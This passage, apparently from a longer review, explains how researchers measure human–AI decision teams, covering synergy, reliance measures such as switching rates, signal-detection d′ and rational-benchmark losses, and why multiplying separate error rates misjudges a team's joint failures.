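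The percentage also depends on how the maximum possible is defined. If the maximum is what the team would achieve by always choosing the answer of whichever member was right, the 25-case team realised four of a possible eight, or 50%.

A team that keeps every answer its members agree on beats the AI if and only if the person corrects more of the AI's mistakes than the number of right AI answers they reject. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) derives general conditions for synergy, which also depend on the members correcting each other's errors.

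Beating the best member gets harder as the AI improves. If the AI is right on 97 of 100 cases, a person who corrects all three mistakes improves on its score only by spoiling no more than two right answers. In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues also found what they call a "dominance trap", in which people become less inclined to correct an AI that has a strong advantage over them. Correcting such an AI less often may be sensible, but it leaves more of the AI's mistakes uncaught.

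### One AI accuracy, two tasks

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the importance of the person's own skill with two tasks from *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023). People judged whether hotel reviews were fake in one task and identified birds in photographs in the other.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Team | Augmentation | Synergy |
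|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fake hotel reviews** | 73% | 55% | 69% | +14 | −4 |
| **Bird images** | 73% | 81% | 90% | +9 | +9 |

The team did worse than the AI on reviews but better than either member on birds, even though the AI's accuracy, the interface and the pool of online workers were the same for both tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust their own judgement over the AI's. On this view, the people judging birds could tell which of the AI's answers were wrong, while those judging reviews mostly couldn't.

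That is plausible, but the experiment can't prove it, because the tasks differed in more than people's skill. One used text and had two possible answers, while the other used images and had ten. Each group also had only about 25 people.

Cabrera and colleagues used a simulated AI. They fixed its answers in advance so that everyone saw it get 22 of 30 items right, and told participants it was 90% accurate. It was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items but only three of ten items from two troublesome groups, such as very short reviews. The team scores in the table come from people who were also warned, on each of those ten items, how badly the AI did on that type. On both tasks, people who saw the AI's answers without warnings did not do significantly better overall than people working alone.

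There were only two possible answers, so someone who knew nothing about hotel reviews could have used the warnings to score 26 out of 30, or 87%, by accepting the AI's answer on the 20 ordinary items and reversing it on the ten marked ones. Participants scored 69%. So besides having trouble judging reviews, they didn't make full use of what the researchers had told them about the AI. Cabrera and colleagues think the warnings may not have made it clear enough what to do.

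A third task, on satellite images, also fits the hypothesis poorly. People alone scored about 90%, so they should have been excellent at judging when to overrule the AI, but neither the AI nor the warnings significantly improved their score. This may be only because they had little room to improve.

A better test would keep the task, the items and the AI the same and train a randomly chosen half of the participants to do the task well. If the trained half were then better at spotting the AI's mistakes, skill would be the likely cause.

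### Combining the answers with a model

A statistical model, rather than a person, can combine the human and AI answers. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) collected labels from people and image-recognition programs for 4,800 images, and built a model that infers the most probable label from a pair of answers.

A simplified example shows why accuracy alone isn't enough for this. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the person is right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated. When they disagree, the chance that the AI is the one who is right is

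**(0.8 × 0.3) ÷ (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 63%**

A model given only these accuracies will therefore choose the AI's answer in every disagreement, and the team will be exactly as accurate as the AI. To do better, the model needs information about the particular case, such as how confident the person is. If the person is right 90% of the time when they feel sure, a confident person who disagrees with the AI has about a 69% chance of being right, and the model should choose the person's answer.

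Steyvers and colleagues built a model that uses confidence in this way. People rate their confidence as low, medium or high, and the programs give a probability for every label. The model assumes that each member has a hidden score for each label, which tends to be higher for the true label. It uses images with known labels to estimate how informative each member's scores are. It also estimates how strongly the two members' scores correlate once the true label is taken into account.

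That correlation limits the gain. If two members are equally good, the strength of the pair is

**r = s × √(2 ÷ (1 + ρ))**

Here s is how clearly each member's scores separate right labels from wrong ones, and ρ is the correlation. The pair is about 41% stronger than one member when there is no correlation, but no stronger when the correlation is perfect, because the second opinion only repeats the first. The model implies the following for two members who are each right 75% of the time on a question with two possible answers.

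| Correlation between the members | Accuracy of the pair |
|---|---|
| 0 | 83% |
| 0.4 | 79% |
| 0.7 | 77% |
| 1 | 75% |

Steyvers and colleagues estimated a correlation of about 0.4 between a person and a program, and about 0.7 between two people or two programs. Mixed pairs have an advantage because people and programs tend to find different images difficult. The advantage can disappear if one member is too weak, as sometimes happened with AlexNet, an older program. Although lower correlation usually helps, higher correlation can help when one member is far better than the other, because the weaker member's score can then be used to estimate part of the stronger one's error.

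Their definition of complementarity differs from synergy as defined above. It requires a human–AI pair to beat both a pair of people and a pair of programs, rather than the best single member of the team. That would suit a hospital deciding whether a doctor's second opinion should come from another doctor or an AI.

The low correlation may not carry over to other tasks or newer AI systems. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) compared people's forecasts of real events with those of language models, and found that their errors generally lacked the structure a team needs to beat its better member. Prompting the models to make different errors had little effect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows in theory that the team can beat both members over a narrower range of AI ability when their information overlaps more. Some correlation is probably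 unavoidable, since some cases are hard for everyone, but *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (2022) proves that a team whose members' errors are correlated can still beat both of them.

More importantly for evaluating a team, nobody in the image study saw anyone else's answer. The combination model estimates how much useful information two separate opinions contain. A doctor who sees the AI's opinion may use much less of that information, or may give up her own correct opinion.

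### Ability alone and ability with an AI

A different kind of model estimates how good each person is at working with an AI. It comes from item-response theory, which test designers use to separate how able a student is from how hard the questions were. In its simplest form:

**Probability of a right answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))**

A person whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. If their ability is one unit above the difficulty, the chance is about 73%.

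In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) model each person as having two abilities, one for working alone and one for working with an AI, and each question as having two corresponding difficulties. They fitted the model to data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered three questions alone and then nine with a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, both of which are now old models.

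People did 24 percentage points better with GPT-4o than alone, and 16 points better with Llama. (An earlier version of the paper, Riedl and Weidmann (2025), put the gains at 29 and 23 points.) The paper calls these gains synergy, but gains over the person alone are augmentation. There was also synergy in the stricter sense, since people working with either model outscored both that model alone and people alone.

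Ability alone and ability with an AI had a correlation of only 0.34, so the people who did best alone were not always the best with an AI. If this holds at work, a hospital can't find its best AI users by testing staff without the AI. But the figure is uncertain, and the correlation was 0.64 among people who answered six questions alone instead of three, which measures solo ability better. Even a correlation of 0.64 leaves a good part of the ability to work with an AI unexplained. Riedl and Weidmann make no claims about individuals, because three questions are far too few to rank anyone.

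Their analysis also offers some evidence that conversation can raise a team's score above what it would be if the team succeeded whenever either member alone did. On questions that both the person and the AI would probably get wrong alone, people with above-average collaborative skill scored about 7 points above that level. The interval runs from 0.2 to 13.5 points, so the effect could be tiny. The effect is also a model estimate, because the people in this part of the analysis answered different questions alone and with the AI.

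### Is synergy evidence of reliability?

A team can show synergy and still have a serious safety problem. Riedl and Weidmann reanalysed an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which 1,621 people either worked alone or saw an AI's answer, confidence and explanation but couldn't discuss them with the AI. On 20 logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, people alone scored 58%, the AI 65% and the teams 69%, a synergy of about 4 points over the AI alone.

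Teams did 25 points better than people alone when the AI was right and 14 points worse when it was wrong. Two other tasks, which involved judging whether reviews were positive or negative, showed the same pattern. Across the three tasks, teams did worse than people alone on all 23 questions the AI got wrong. A hospital that bought an AI to help catch its pharmacists' mistakes would get that help, but the pharmacists would be worse at catching the AI's mistakes than their solo scores suggest.

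The synergy itself is also uncertain. When Riedl and Weidmann treated the LSAT questions as a sample from all similar questions the researchers could have chosen, the interval for the gain ran from −2.1 to 9.9 points, which includes zero. The gains on the two review tasks passed the same check.

Synergy measures how much better a team does than its best member, so even a large and well-established synergy doesn't show that the team is reliable. If a person and an AI are each right on 30% of cases and together reach 45%, their synergy is 15 percentage points, but they are still wrong more than half the time, which is too often to trust them with patients.

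Conversely, a team with negative synergy can be the safer choice. In the earlier example of 1,000 prescriptions, a team that stops all ten dangerous ones but also holds back 15 harmless ones scores 98.5%, against 99% for an AI that approves everything. The team's synergy is −0.5 points, but no patient gets a dangerous drug. If an AI never makes a mistake, the team can't have positive synergy, but it is perfectly reliable as long as the person always follows the AI.

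Sometimes the comparison with the AI alone doesn't matter, because a person has to be involved. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* observes that people can often improve simply by always following a more accurate AI, which raises the question of why they are involved at all, legal and ethical reasons aside. Those reasons are often decisive, and Vaccaro and colleagues note that augmentation is a useful measure where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. If a pharmacist must sign every prescription, the hospital in the invented example can't choose the AI's 80. It has to choose between the pharmacist's 70 and the team's 78.

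Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, accept most of these objections but still defend the measure. They start from reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. A patient usually can't check a diagnosis herself, so she needs reasons to think that the doctor and the AI, working as they usually do, tend to get such diagnoses right. A record of the team outperforming both the doctor alone and the AI alone is one such reason, because it is evidence that the two correct each other's mistakes, though Ferrario and colleagues consider such a record neither necessary nor sufficient.

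Ferrario and colleagues group complementarity with other evidence of how well the team performs, such as how its errors fall on different groups of patients. A second kind of evidence concerns whether the procedure meets the field's scientific standards, including testing under the intended conditions of use. A third concerns the institution, such as whether it trains staff, monitors results and rechecks the system after an update. In one example, a student called Jack cross-checks a chatbot's maths against his textbooks and regularly catches its errors, while the chatbot sometimes catches his. The pair has a good record of complementarity, but Ferrario and colleagues still rate its reliability as low because nobody has properly tested the chatbot for the task and no institution supports its use.

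They also want evaluators to count the cost of any gain:

**Net gain = synergy − λ × cost**

The extra work can be measured in minutes of staff time, in which case λ is the smallest improvement the institution requires for each extra minute. Suppose that over 100 cases, a hospital team makes three fewer errors than its better member but takes 200 more minutes. If the hospital sets λ at 0.01 fewer errors per minute, the net gain is 3 − (0.01 × 200) = 1, so the extra time is worthwhile. If it sets λ at 0.02, the net gain is 3 − (0.02 × 200) = −1, and the extra time is not worthwhile.

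Ferrario and colleagues suggest that high-risk institutions such as hospitals would set λ high because staff time is expensive. This seems backwards. When a mistake can kill someone, a hospital should be willing to spend more minutes to prevent each error, which means a lower λ.

The defence makes a convincing case for treating complementarity as one kind of evidence among several. It is less helpful when the evidence conflicts, because it has no general rule for weighing a good record against, say, poor monitoring. It also relies on philosophical argument and invented examples, so it remains an open empirical question whether teams with a record of complementarity go on to make fewer mistakes. Its advice that regulators should not make complementarity a legal requirement still seems right, since developers would then have a reason to aim for results slightly above the better member's and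 neglect everything else that makes a team reliable.

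## Do people follow the AI when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong?

The person and the AI together get 78 of the 100 invented cases right, two fewer than the AI alone. This suggests the person should follow the AI more often. But if the person also gave up six right answers because the AI disagreed, it seems they should follow it less often.

Human–AI teams would benefit from appropriate reliance, which means following the AI when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Questionnaires measure this poorly. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's stated reliance had a correlation of only 0.43 with how often they followed the AI's advice. Researchers therefore compare people's decisions with the AI's advice.

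Suppose Ana and Ben reach 78 in the two ways described earlier. In the 20 cases where the AI disagrees with them and is right, Ana adopts its answer 14 times and Ben 10 times. In the 10 cases where it disagrees and is wrong, Ana adopts its answer 6 times and Ben twice. Both keep their answer whenever the AI agrees with it.

### Agreement and switching rates

The simplest measures count how often people end up with the AI's answer. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines two of them:

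**Agreement rate = final decisions that match the AI's ÷ all decisions**

**Switching rate = decisions switched to the AI's answer ÷ initial disagreements**

If every question is yes-or-no, Ana's agreement rate is 90% and Ben's is 82%. These figures are hard to interpret because someone who never looked at the AI's answers would still agree with it on 70 cases. The switching rate avoids this problem by counting only the disagreements. It is 67% for Ana and 40% for Ben but, like the trust scale, it doesn't show whether they switched on the right cases.

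Some studies instead count how often people accept wrong advice. Ana ends up with the AI's answer on 16 of the 20 cases it got wrong, or 80%, but on ten of those 16 she had already made the same mistake by herself. Lee therefore separates "accept-on-wrong", which would count all 16, from "changed-to-wrong", which would count only the six where she abandoned a right answer.

Many researchers don't make this distinction. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found that ten judged it only by whether people followed right advice and rejected wrong advice in the end. Eight reported agreement rates and eight switching rates. The review excluded studies that used only such simple measures, so these measures are probably more common in the field as a whole.

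### Two conditional rates

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a pair of measures that ten of the 22 experiments have adopted at least in part. The person answers first, sees the AI's advice and then gives a final answer. This makes it possible to calculate:

**Relative AI reliance = times the person adopts right advice ÷ cases where only the AI was right**

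**Relative self-reliance = times the person keeps a right answer ÷ cases where only the person was right**

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| **Relative AI reliance** | 14 ÷ 20 = 0.70 | 10 ÷ 20 = 0.50 |
| **Relative self-reliance** | 4 ÷ 10 = 0.40 | 8 ÷ 10 = 0.80 |
| **Team's score** | 60 + 14 + 4 = 78 | 60 + 10 + 8 = 78 |

The rate at which an AI misleads people depends heavily on the denominator. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams of people answering questions with AI help missed 3.9% of their opportunities for help, and the AI misled them on 1.7% of the questions they had initially got right. The 1.7% may understate how readily people follow wrong advice, because the AI may also have been right on many of those questions, so it could not have misled anyone on them. By the same method, the AI misled Ana on six of the 70 cases she had got right, or 9%, but on 60% of the cases where she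 had been right and the AI was wrong.

Schemmer and colleagues leave out the cases where the person and the AI agree from the start, because an unchanged answer doesn't show whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. That makes sense for measuring reliance, but it excludes ten of Ana's 22 mistakes. The AI may have done harm in those cases too. A doctor who is unsure of a wrong diagnosis might order another test, but probably won't if an AI agrees with her.

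*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* models one way people can misjudge an AI's advice, called correlation neglect. People treat the AI's opinion as independent evidence even when it is based on test results they have already considered, so they count the same evidence twice. In the model, this can make people do worse with an AI than without one, even if its advice is informative. There is also some evidence that people are misled when an AI agrees with their mistakes. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, the share of missed opportunities for help rose to 64.5% when the AI backed a team's wrong answer.

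The two rates are also easy to misread. Schemmer and colleagues asked 199 people to judge whether each of 16 hotel reviews was fake. Among those who saw the AI's verdict without an explanation, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance was 71.9%. Schemmer and colleagues took the second figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

When the AI's advice was wrong, people kept a right answer 71.9% of the time, so they adopted wrong advice 28.1% of the time, almost exactly as often as they adopted right advice. Switching at random on 29% of the disagreements would have produced nearly the same results.

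The other participants also saw which words had most influenced the AI. They adopted right advice 38.9% of the time and wrong advice 30.5% of the time, so they seemed slightly able to tell the two apart, but the improvement in adopting right advice was only borderline significant.

### Signal detection

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study tasks like hearing a faint tone in noise, distinguishes between how well a person can tell right advice from wrong and how willing they are to accept advice in general. Suppose that advice contradicting a person varies in how convincing it seems, and that right advice seems more convincing on average. The person accepts any advice that seems convincing enough to pass their threshold.

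Let H be the share of right opposing advice they accept and F the share of wrong opposing advice they accept. If convincingness follows a bell curve of the same width for both kinds of advice, then:

**d′ = z(H) − z(F)**

**c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]**

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The first measure, d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well a person can tell right advice from wrong, and is zero for someone who can't tell them apart. The second, c, is the threshold. A positive c means the person tends to reject advice, and a negative c means they tend to accept it.

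Ana has a d′ of 0.27 and a c of −0.39. Ben has a d′ of 0.84 and a c of +0.42. Ben is much better at recognising when the AI is right, but he is so reluctant to change his mind that he scores no better than Ana.

The best threshold depends on how often the AI is right when it disagrees, and on the stakes:

**Best c = ln(k × wrong ÷ right) ÷ d′**

"Wrong" and "right" are the numbers of disagreements in which the AI is wrong and right, and k is how many times worse it is to accept wrong advice than to reject right advice. If both mistakes are equally bad, Ben's best c is ln(10 ÷ 20) ÷ 0.84, or about −0.82. With that threshold he would average about 81, just above the AI's 80. Ana can't tell right from wrong advice well enough to do this, so her best policy is to follow the AI almost every time. If accepting wrong advice were four times as bad as rejecting right advice, Ben's best c would be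 +0.82, and his actual threshold would make him too willing to accept advice rather than too reluctant.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to ten datasets with over 41,000 human judgements, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. When the AI disagreed with them, people adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and rejected it 80% of the time if it was wrong. These averages imply a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6, so people were poor at telling good advice from bad and reluctant to take it.

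Berger and colleagues compared this with a procedure in which a person and the AI answer separately, and a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks any tie. By their calculations, this would be more accurate in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. The tiebreakers sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right and 53% when it was wrong, which implies a d′ of about 0.5, hardly better than that of people who saw the advice. The gain seems to have come mainly from siding with the AI more often, which raised accuracy because the AI was usually right. On cases the AI got wrong, the procedure was about 12 percentage points less accurate than people taking advice, so it might not suit a hospital that mainly wants protection from AI mistakes.

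A reliance score can improve for the same reason. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to the AI's advice raised the share of decisions showing appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations made people follow the AI more whether it was right or wrong, and the increase did not differ measurably between the two cases. The paper rightly warns against concluding that the explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

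Researchers can also apply signal detection to the task itself. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. A "hit" meant finding a theme that was there, whether or not the AI had found it. Some participants saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, while others worked alone or explored the evidence without a recommendation. Accuracy and d′ did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say that a theme was present (their c was 0.19 to 0.34 lower).

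Benk and Miller call this a hidden bias, and an accuracy score would not have shown it. But it may not have been harmful. People without AI help were very reluctant to say that a theme was present, with an estimated c of 1.16, so the recommendations moved them closer to neutral. The claim that experts are just as susceptible also needs better evidence, because the participants were members of the public and the study found only that task knowledge had no clear effect on c.

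### Comparison with a rational decision-maker

A d′ of 0.27 is poor, but it doesn't show how many cases Ana could have got right with the information she had. To measure this, *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares people with an imaginary rational decision-maker. This decision-maker sees the case, the person's own answer and the AI's answer, knows how likely each answer is to be right, and picks one of the two.

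The comparison uses four scores. The baseline is the score from always using the better member's answer. The benchmark is the rational decision-maker's score. A third score is the best that the rational decision-maker could do if forced to follow the AI in the same share of disagreements as the real person. The last is the person's actual score. The losses are then:

**Reliance loss = (benchmark − best score at the person's own rate) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)**

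**Discrimination loss = (best score at the person's own rate − actual score) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)**

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline** | 80 | 80 |
| **Benchmark** | 90 | 90 |
| **Share of disagreements where they follow the AI** | 67% | 40% |
| **Best score at that rate** | 90 | 82 |
| **Actual score** | 78 | 78 |
| **Reliance loss** | 0 | 0.8 |
| **Discrimination loss** | 1.2 | 0.4 |

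Ana should follow the AI as often as she does now, but in different cases. She follows it on 20 of the 30 disagreements, as often as the rational decision-maker would. All 12 of her lost points are therefore discrimination loss, which comes from choosing the wrong cases. Her discrimination loss exceeds 1 because her team does worse than the baseline. Ben loses eight points by following the AI too rarely and four by choosing the wrong cases.

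Signal detection suggested that Ana should almost always follow the AI, but under this framework she already follows it about as often as she should. The two results differ because signal detection takes her poor judgement of advice as given, while the benchmark assumes that she could judge it perfectly. The benchmark is more useful if a hospital can train her to judge advice better. Otherwise, she should probably just follow the AI, as long as accepting wrong advice is no worse than rejecting right advice.

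A benchmark of 90 is often unrealistic, because the available information may not show whether the person or the AI is right. Suppose that 18 of the 30 disagreements involve common drugs, where the AI is right 16 times, and 12 involve rare drugs, where it is right four times. If nothing else distinguishes the cases, the best policy is to follow the AI on common drugs and overrule it on rare ones, which gives a benchmark of 84.

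Someone who followed this policy perfectly would still adopt wrong advice twice and reject right advice four times. Schemmer and colleagues' two rates would each be 0.80, even though the person had made the best possible decision every time. Schemmer and colleagues accept that nobody can detect random errors and that a perfect score is mostly theoretical. A rate of 0.80 could therefore be a sign of carelessness in one job and the best anyone could do in another.

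Estimating the benchmark from real data is difficult because almost every scan or document is unique. Guo and colleagues calculate an upper bound by assuming the rational decision-maker could have known each case's outcome. This gives 90 for Ana and Ben. The upper bound makes people look worse than they are, because it counts bad luck as discrimination loss. For a lower bound, Guo and colleagues group similar cases, find the best choice for each group, and check the result on data they set aside.

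They reanalysed three earlier experiments, mainly with the upper bound, and report that the lower bound supported the same conclusions. One was the experiment with law school entrance questions described above. The researchers who ran it suspected that explanations hadn't helped because they made people rely on the AI too much. People did rely on it slightly too much, but this lowered their performance very little. Misjudging which questions to follow the AI on lowered it far more, so reducing their trust in the AI would hardly have helped.

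In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that the benchmark was barely higher than the baseline, so no explanation could have produced much synergy. The last experiment asked people to predict whether defendants would be rearrested. The AI's help improved their predictions when they gave a probability, but made little difference when they answered yes or no. A study's answer format can therefore affect whether an AI appears to help.

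### How much of the AI's information do people use?

The 2024 framework only allows a choice between two answers. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) remove this restriction in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*. They calculate the score a rational decision-maker could achieve by seeing only someone's decisions. If the decisions closely track the truth, this score is high, even if the person tends to be overconfident or too cautious. The information value of the decisions is the difference between this score and the one the decision-maker could achieve knowing only how common each outcome is.

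In data on detecting fake videos, the AI's predictions contained about 65% of the information value available from all the sources in the analysis. People's own judgements contained about 15%. The judgements people made after seeing the AI's predictions contained only about 30%, so people failed to use more than half of the useful information in those predictions.

They also tested whether the measure can help choose an AI, in an experiment where 421 people estimated house prices before and after seeing an AI's estimate. The two AIs were about equally accurate, but one used two facts about each house that people saw only under meaningless labels, so it had more to add to what they knew. It reduced people's average error by 6.2 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for the other. The gap was wider, at 6.9 against 5.3, when the screen highlighted where the AI was adding something new. The experiment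 shows that the measure can identify the better AI when researchers deliberately give one AI more to add. It is weaker evidence for hospitals, where nobody knows in advance what an AI can add to the doctors' knowledge.

### Does asking for a first answer change the result?

Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a procedure with more than one step, usually one where people answer before seeing the AI's advice. Many workplaces show the advice immediately. People who have already answered may be reluctant to change their answer, which would make them look more independent than they are at work. Answering first may also improve reliance by making people think harder. Raees and Papangelis list techniques that force people to think before accepting advice among the few that improve reliance.

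The rearrest experiment found no clear difference in accuracy between the two procedures, but Guo and colleagues' reanalysis suggests that this conclusion should be re-examined. Even equal accuracy wouldn't show that people rely on the AI in the same way under both procedures, since Ana and Ben are equally accurate but rely on it very differently.

A control group that works without the AI makes the first answer unnecessary. If people never change an answer that the AI agrees with, as Berger and colleagues assume, simple algebra gives both acceptance rates:

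**H = (accuracy with AI − accuracy alone) ÷ (1 − accuracy alone)**, on cases the AI gets right

**F = 1 − (accuracy with AI ÷ accuracy alone)**, on cases the AI gets wrong

On the 80 cases the AI gets right, people like Ana score 75% alone and 92.5% with its help, so H is 17.5 ÷ 25, or 0.70. On the 20 it gets wrong, they score 50% alone and 20% with its help, so F is 30 ÷ 50, or 0.60. These are the same rates as before, and nobody had to give a first answer. But they describe a group, so they can't show which members are like Ana and which are like Ben.

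The assumption can also fail. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw the AI's top two answers on 122 items where confidence was low. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on items the AI got right and by 5.3 points on items it got wrong, though the second increase could have been chance. The formula would then give a negative F, which is impossible. Presumably, it fails here because the AI's second answer was sometimes right.

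A control group can show whether an AI's mistakes do harm, even without the formula. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared raters who had various kinds of AI help with unassisted raters. On items the AI got wrong, raters who saw its judgement, evidence and reasoning had less than half the odds of being right compared with unassisted raters. Raters who saw only its judgement did slightly worse than unassisted raters, but the difference was not statistically significant. A persuasive argument for a wrong answer may well do more harm than the answer alone.

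### Too few mistakes to measure

Ana's 100 cases include only ten where she was right and the AI was wrong. She kept her answer on four of them, but the 95% confidence interval for her true rate runs from about 12% to 74%. The interval for adopting right advice runs from about 46% to 88%. The data can't show that she can tell right advice from wrong advice at all. The problem gets worse as AI improves. If an AI is right 98% of the time, 100 cases will contain about two mistakes, and the person may not have known the right answer in either case.

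The formula for d′ can also fail when there are few cases. If Ben sees three pieces of wrong advice and rejects all three, his F is zero, z(F) is minus infinity and his d′ is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends a standard correction that adds 0.5 to the number of times he followed wrong advice and 1 to the number of pieces of wrong advice he saw, which makes F equal to 0.5 ÷ 4, or 12.5%. The resulting d′ is finite but depends heavily on the correction. If Ben had rejected 30 out of 30, his corrected F would be 1.6%.

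Researchers can instead choose cases so that the AI is wrong more often. Schemmer and colleagues used an AI that was 86% accurate, but they picked reviews so that it was wrong about half of the ones participants saw. This gave them plenty of mistakes to study, but it may also explain some of the participants' reluctance to follow the AI, if participants noticed how often it seemed wrong.

### Conversations without a single piece of advice

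All of these measures require a definite piece of advice that a person can accept or reject. A doctor talking with a language model may get several suggestions, reject one, ask for more detail on another, and write a treatment plan that combines a third with an idea of her own. Her questions also affect the advice. If she leaves out a symptom, the model may give a wrong answer that it would otherwise have avoided, and it is unclear whether to count this as the model's mistake or hers.

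*Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), a field study of students' conversations with ChatGPT, draws on Schemmer and colleagues' framework, which works best for questions with known answers. Even then, students often ask for help because they don't yet have an answer, so there may be no initial answer to compare with the final one. Raees and Papangelis found that researchers have developed reliance measures mostly for one-off interactions and classification tasks with fixed right answers, and that measures for generative AI have been studied far too little.

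One solution is to measure reliance on individual statements. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes tests in which a person checks a text that contains a known number of unsupported statements among true ones. The evaluator calculates d′ and c from the share of unsupported statements the person corrects and the share of true ones they wrongly change. A "hit" now means catching a mistake rather than accepting good advice, so a negative c indicates a suspicious reader instead of a trusting one.

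This test works for written text, where a person who changes nothing and a person who changes everything both get a d′ of around zero. But it only covers mistakes that appear in the text. If the model's treatment plan omits a dangerous drug interaction, the doctor has no false statement to correct, and the test would not detect that she missed the omission.

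## Can a team's failure rate be calculated from the failure rates of its parts?

It is much easier to find out how often a person and an AI fail alone than how often they fail together. An evaluator who has the first two numbers may be tempted to multiply them. In the invented set of 100 cases, the person is wrong 30% of the time and the AI 20%, so the share of cases on which both are wrong should be

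**0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06**

or six cases out of 100. If the person always picked the right side in a disagreement, the team would fail on only those six. It actually fails on 22.

This calculation, called the product rule, makes two assumptions that do not hold in the example. The first is that errors are independent, so the AI is no more likely to fail on cases the person gets wrong than on other cases. Both are wrong on ten cases, four more than the rule predicts. The second is that the team chooses the right answer whenever one member has it. If the team keeps every answer its members agree on, the other 12 failures are disagreements in which it chose the wrong answer.

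The four extra cases, or 0.04, are the covariance of the two members' errors:

**P(both wrong) = P(person wrong) × P(AI wrong) + covariance**

A positive covariance means that the person and the AI tend to fail on the same cases, and a negative one means that they tend to fail on different cases. Nobody can work out the covariance from the two error rates, because it depends on which cases each member got wrong. The rates only set limits. Both members can't be wrong more often than the better one is, so the most in this example is 20 cases. The least is zero, because 30 errors and 20 errors fit into 100 cases without overlapping. (If the two error rates added up to more than 100%, some overlap would be unavoidable.)

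### An AI that catches 70% of hazards

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, by Nelu Radpour, relies on the product rule. It responds to LabSafety Bench, a test of how well AI models identify hazards in scientific laboratories. The test's creators concluded that current models were unsafe to deploy because none scored above 70% on hazard identification. Radpour objects that this judges the AI as if it worked alone. If a researcher notices 80% of hazards and an AI notices 70%, they miss 20% and 30%, and multiplying these gives a joint miss rate of 6%.

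If the researcher catches 80% of hazards and the AI catches 70%, their joint miss rate could be anywhere from 0%, where the AI catches every hazard she misses, to 20%, where it misses all of those hazards and some that she catches. In the latter case, the laboratory is no safer than it was without the AI. Even a modest correlation of 0.3 between their errors would raise the joint miss rate to 11.5%, nearly double the 6% expected if their errors were independent.

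The 6% rate also depends on the researcher acting on every correct alert. If she acts on only half of the correct alerts about hazards she had missed, the joint miss rate is 0.2 × (1 − 0.7 × 0.5), or 13%, even with independent errors.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of checks on US food assistance payments, assigns this human step its own rate. The AI flags 80% of the errors it could in principle detect, and reviewers correct 80% of the real errors it flags, so 64% of detectable errors get corrected. Lowering either rate to 60% reduces the total to 48%. In either case, 17 jurisdictions reach the simulation's target if reviewers check only flagged cases. With an AI that flagged every detectable error, 21 would reach it.

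Radpour acknowledges that the gain depends on people acting on the alerts, and that errors become correlated when people defer to the AI. There is still a good case for using an imperfect AI as a second check. People get tired at the end of a night shift and stop noticing hazards they have walked past for months. An AI doesn't, so at least some human lapses should have little to do with which hazards are hard for the AI to detect. In one of Radpour's examples, a tired researcher notices only 50% of hazards. Even if an AI that misses 30% of hazards missed only ones she also missed, the joint miss rate would fall from 50% to 30%, provided she acted on the alerts. A score below 70% is therefore a poor reason to reject an AI as a second check.

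It may be a good reason to reject an AI that designs experiments, a use that LabSafety Bench raises as a particular concern. A mistake in the AI's design of an experiment can create a hazard that wouldn't otherwise exist, and the researcher is then the only check. Radpour also treats false alarms as mere friction, which seems too relaxed, because people who receive many false alerts may start ignoring the correct ones.

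### Why errors overlap

Errors can overlap even if the person and the AI never see each other's answers, because some cases are hard for both. The 100 cases might divide like this:

| | Cases | Person wrong | AI wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Easy** | 50 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| **Hard** | 50 | 25 | 20 | 10 |
| **All** | 100 | 30 | 20 | 10 |

On the hard cases, the person is wrong 50% of the time and the AI 40% of the time. Multiplying these rates gives 20%, or ten of the 50 cases. The product rule therefore gives the right answer within each group but not for the whole set.

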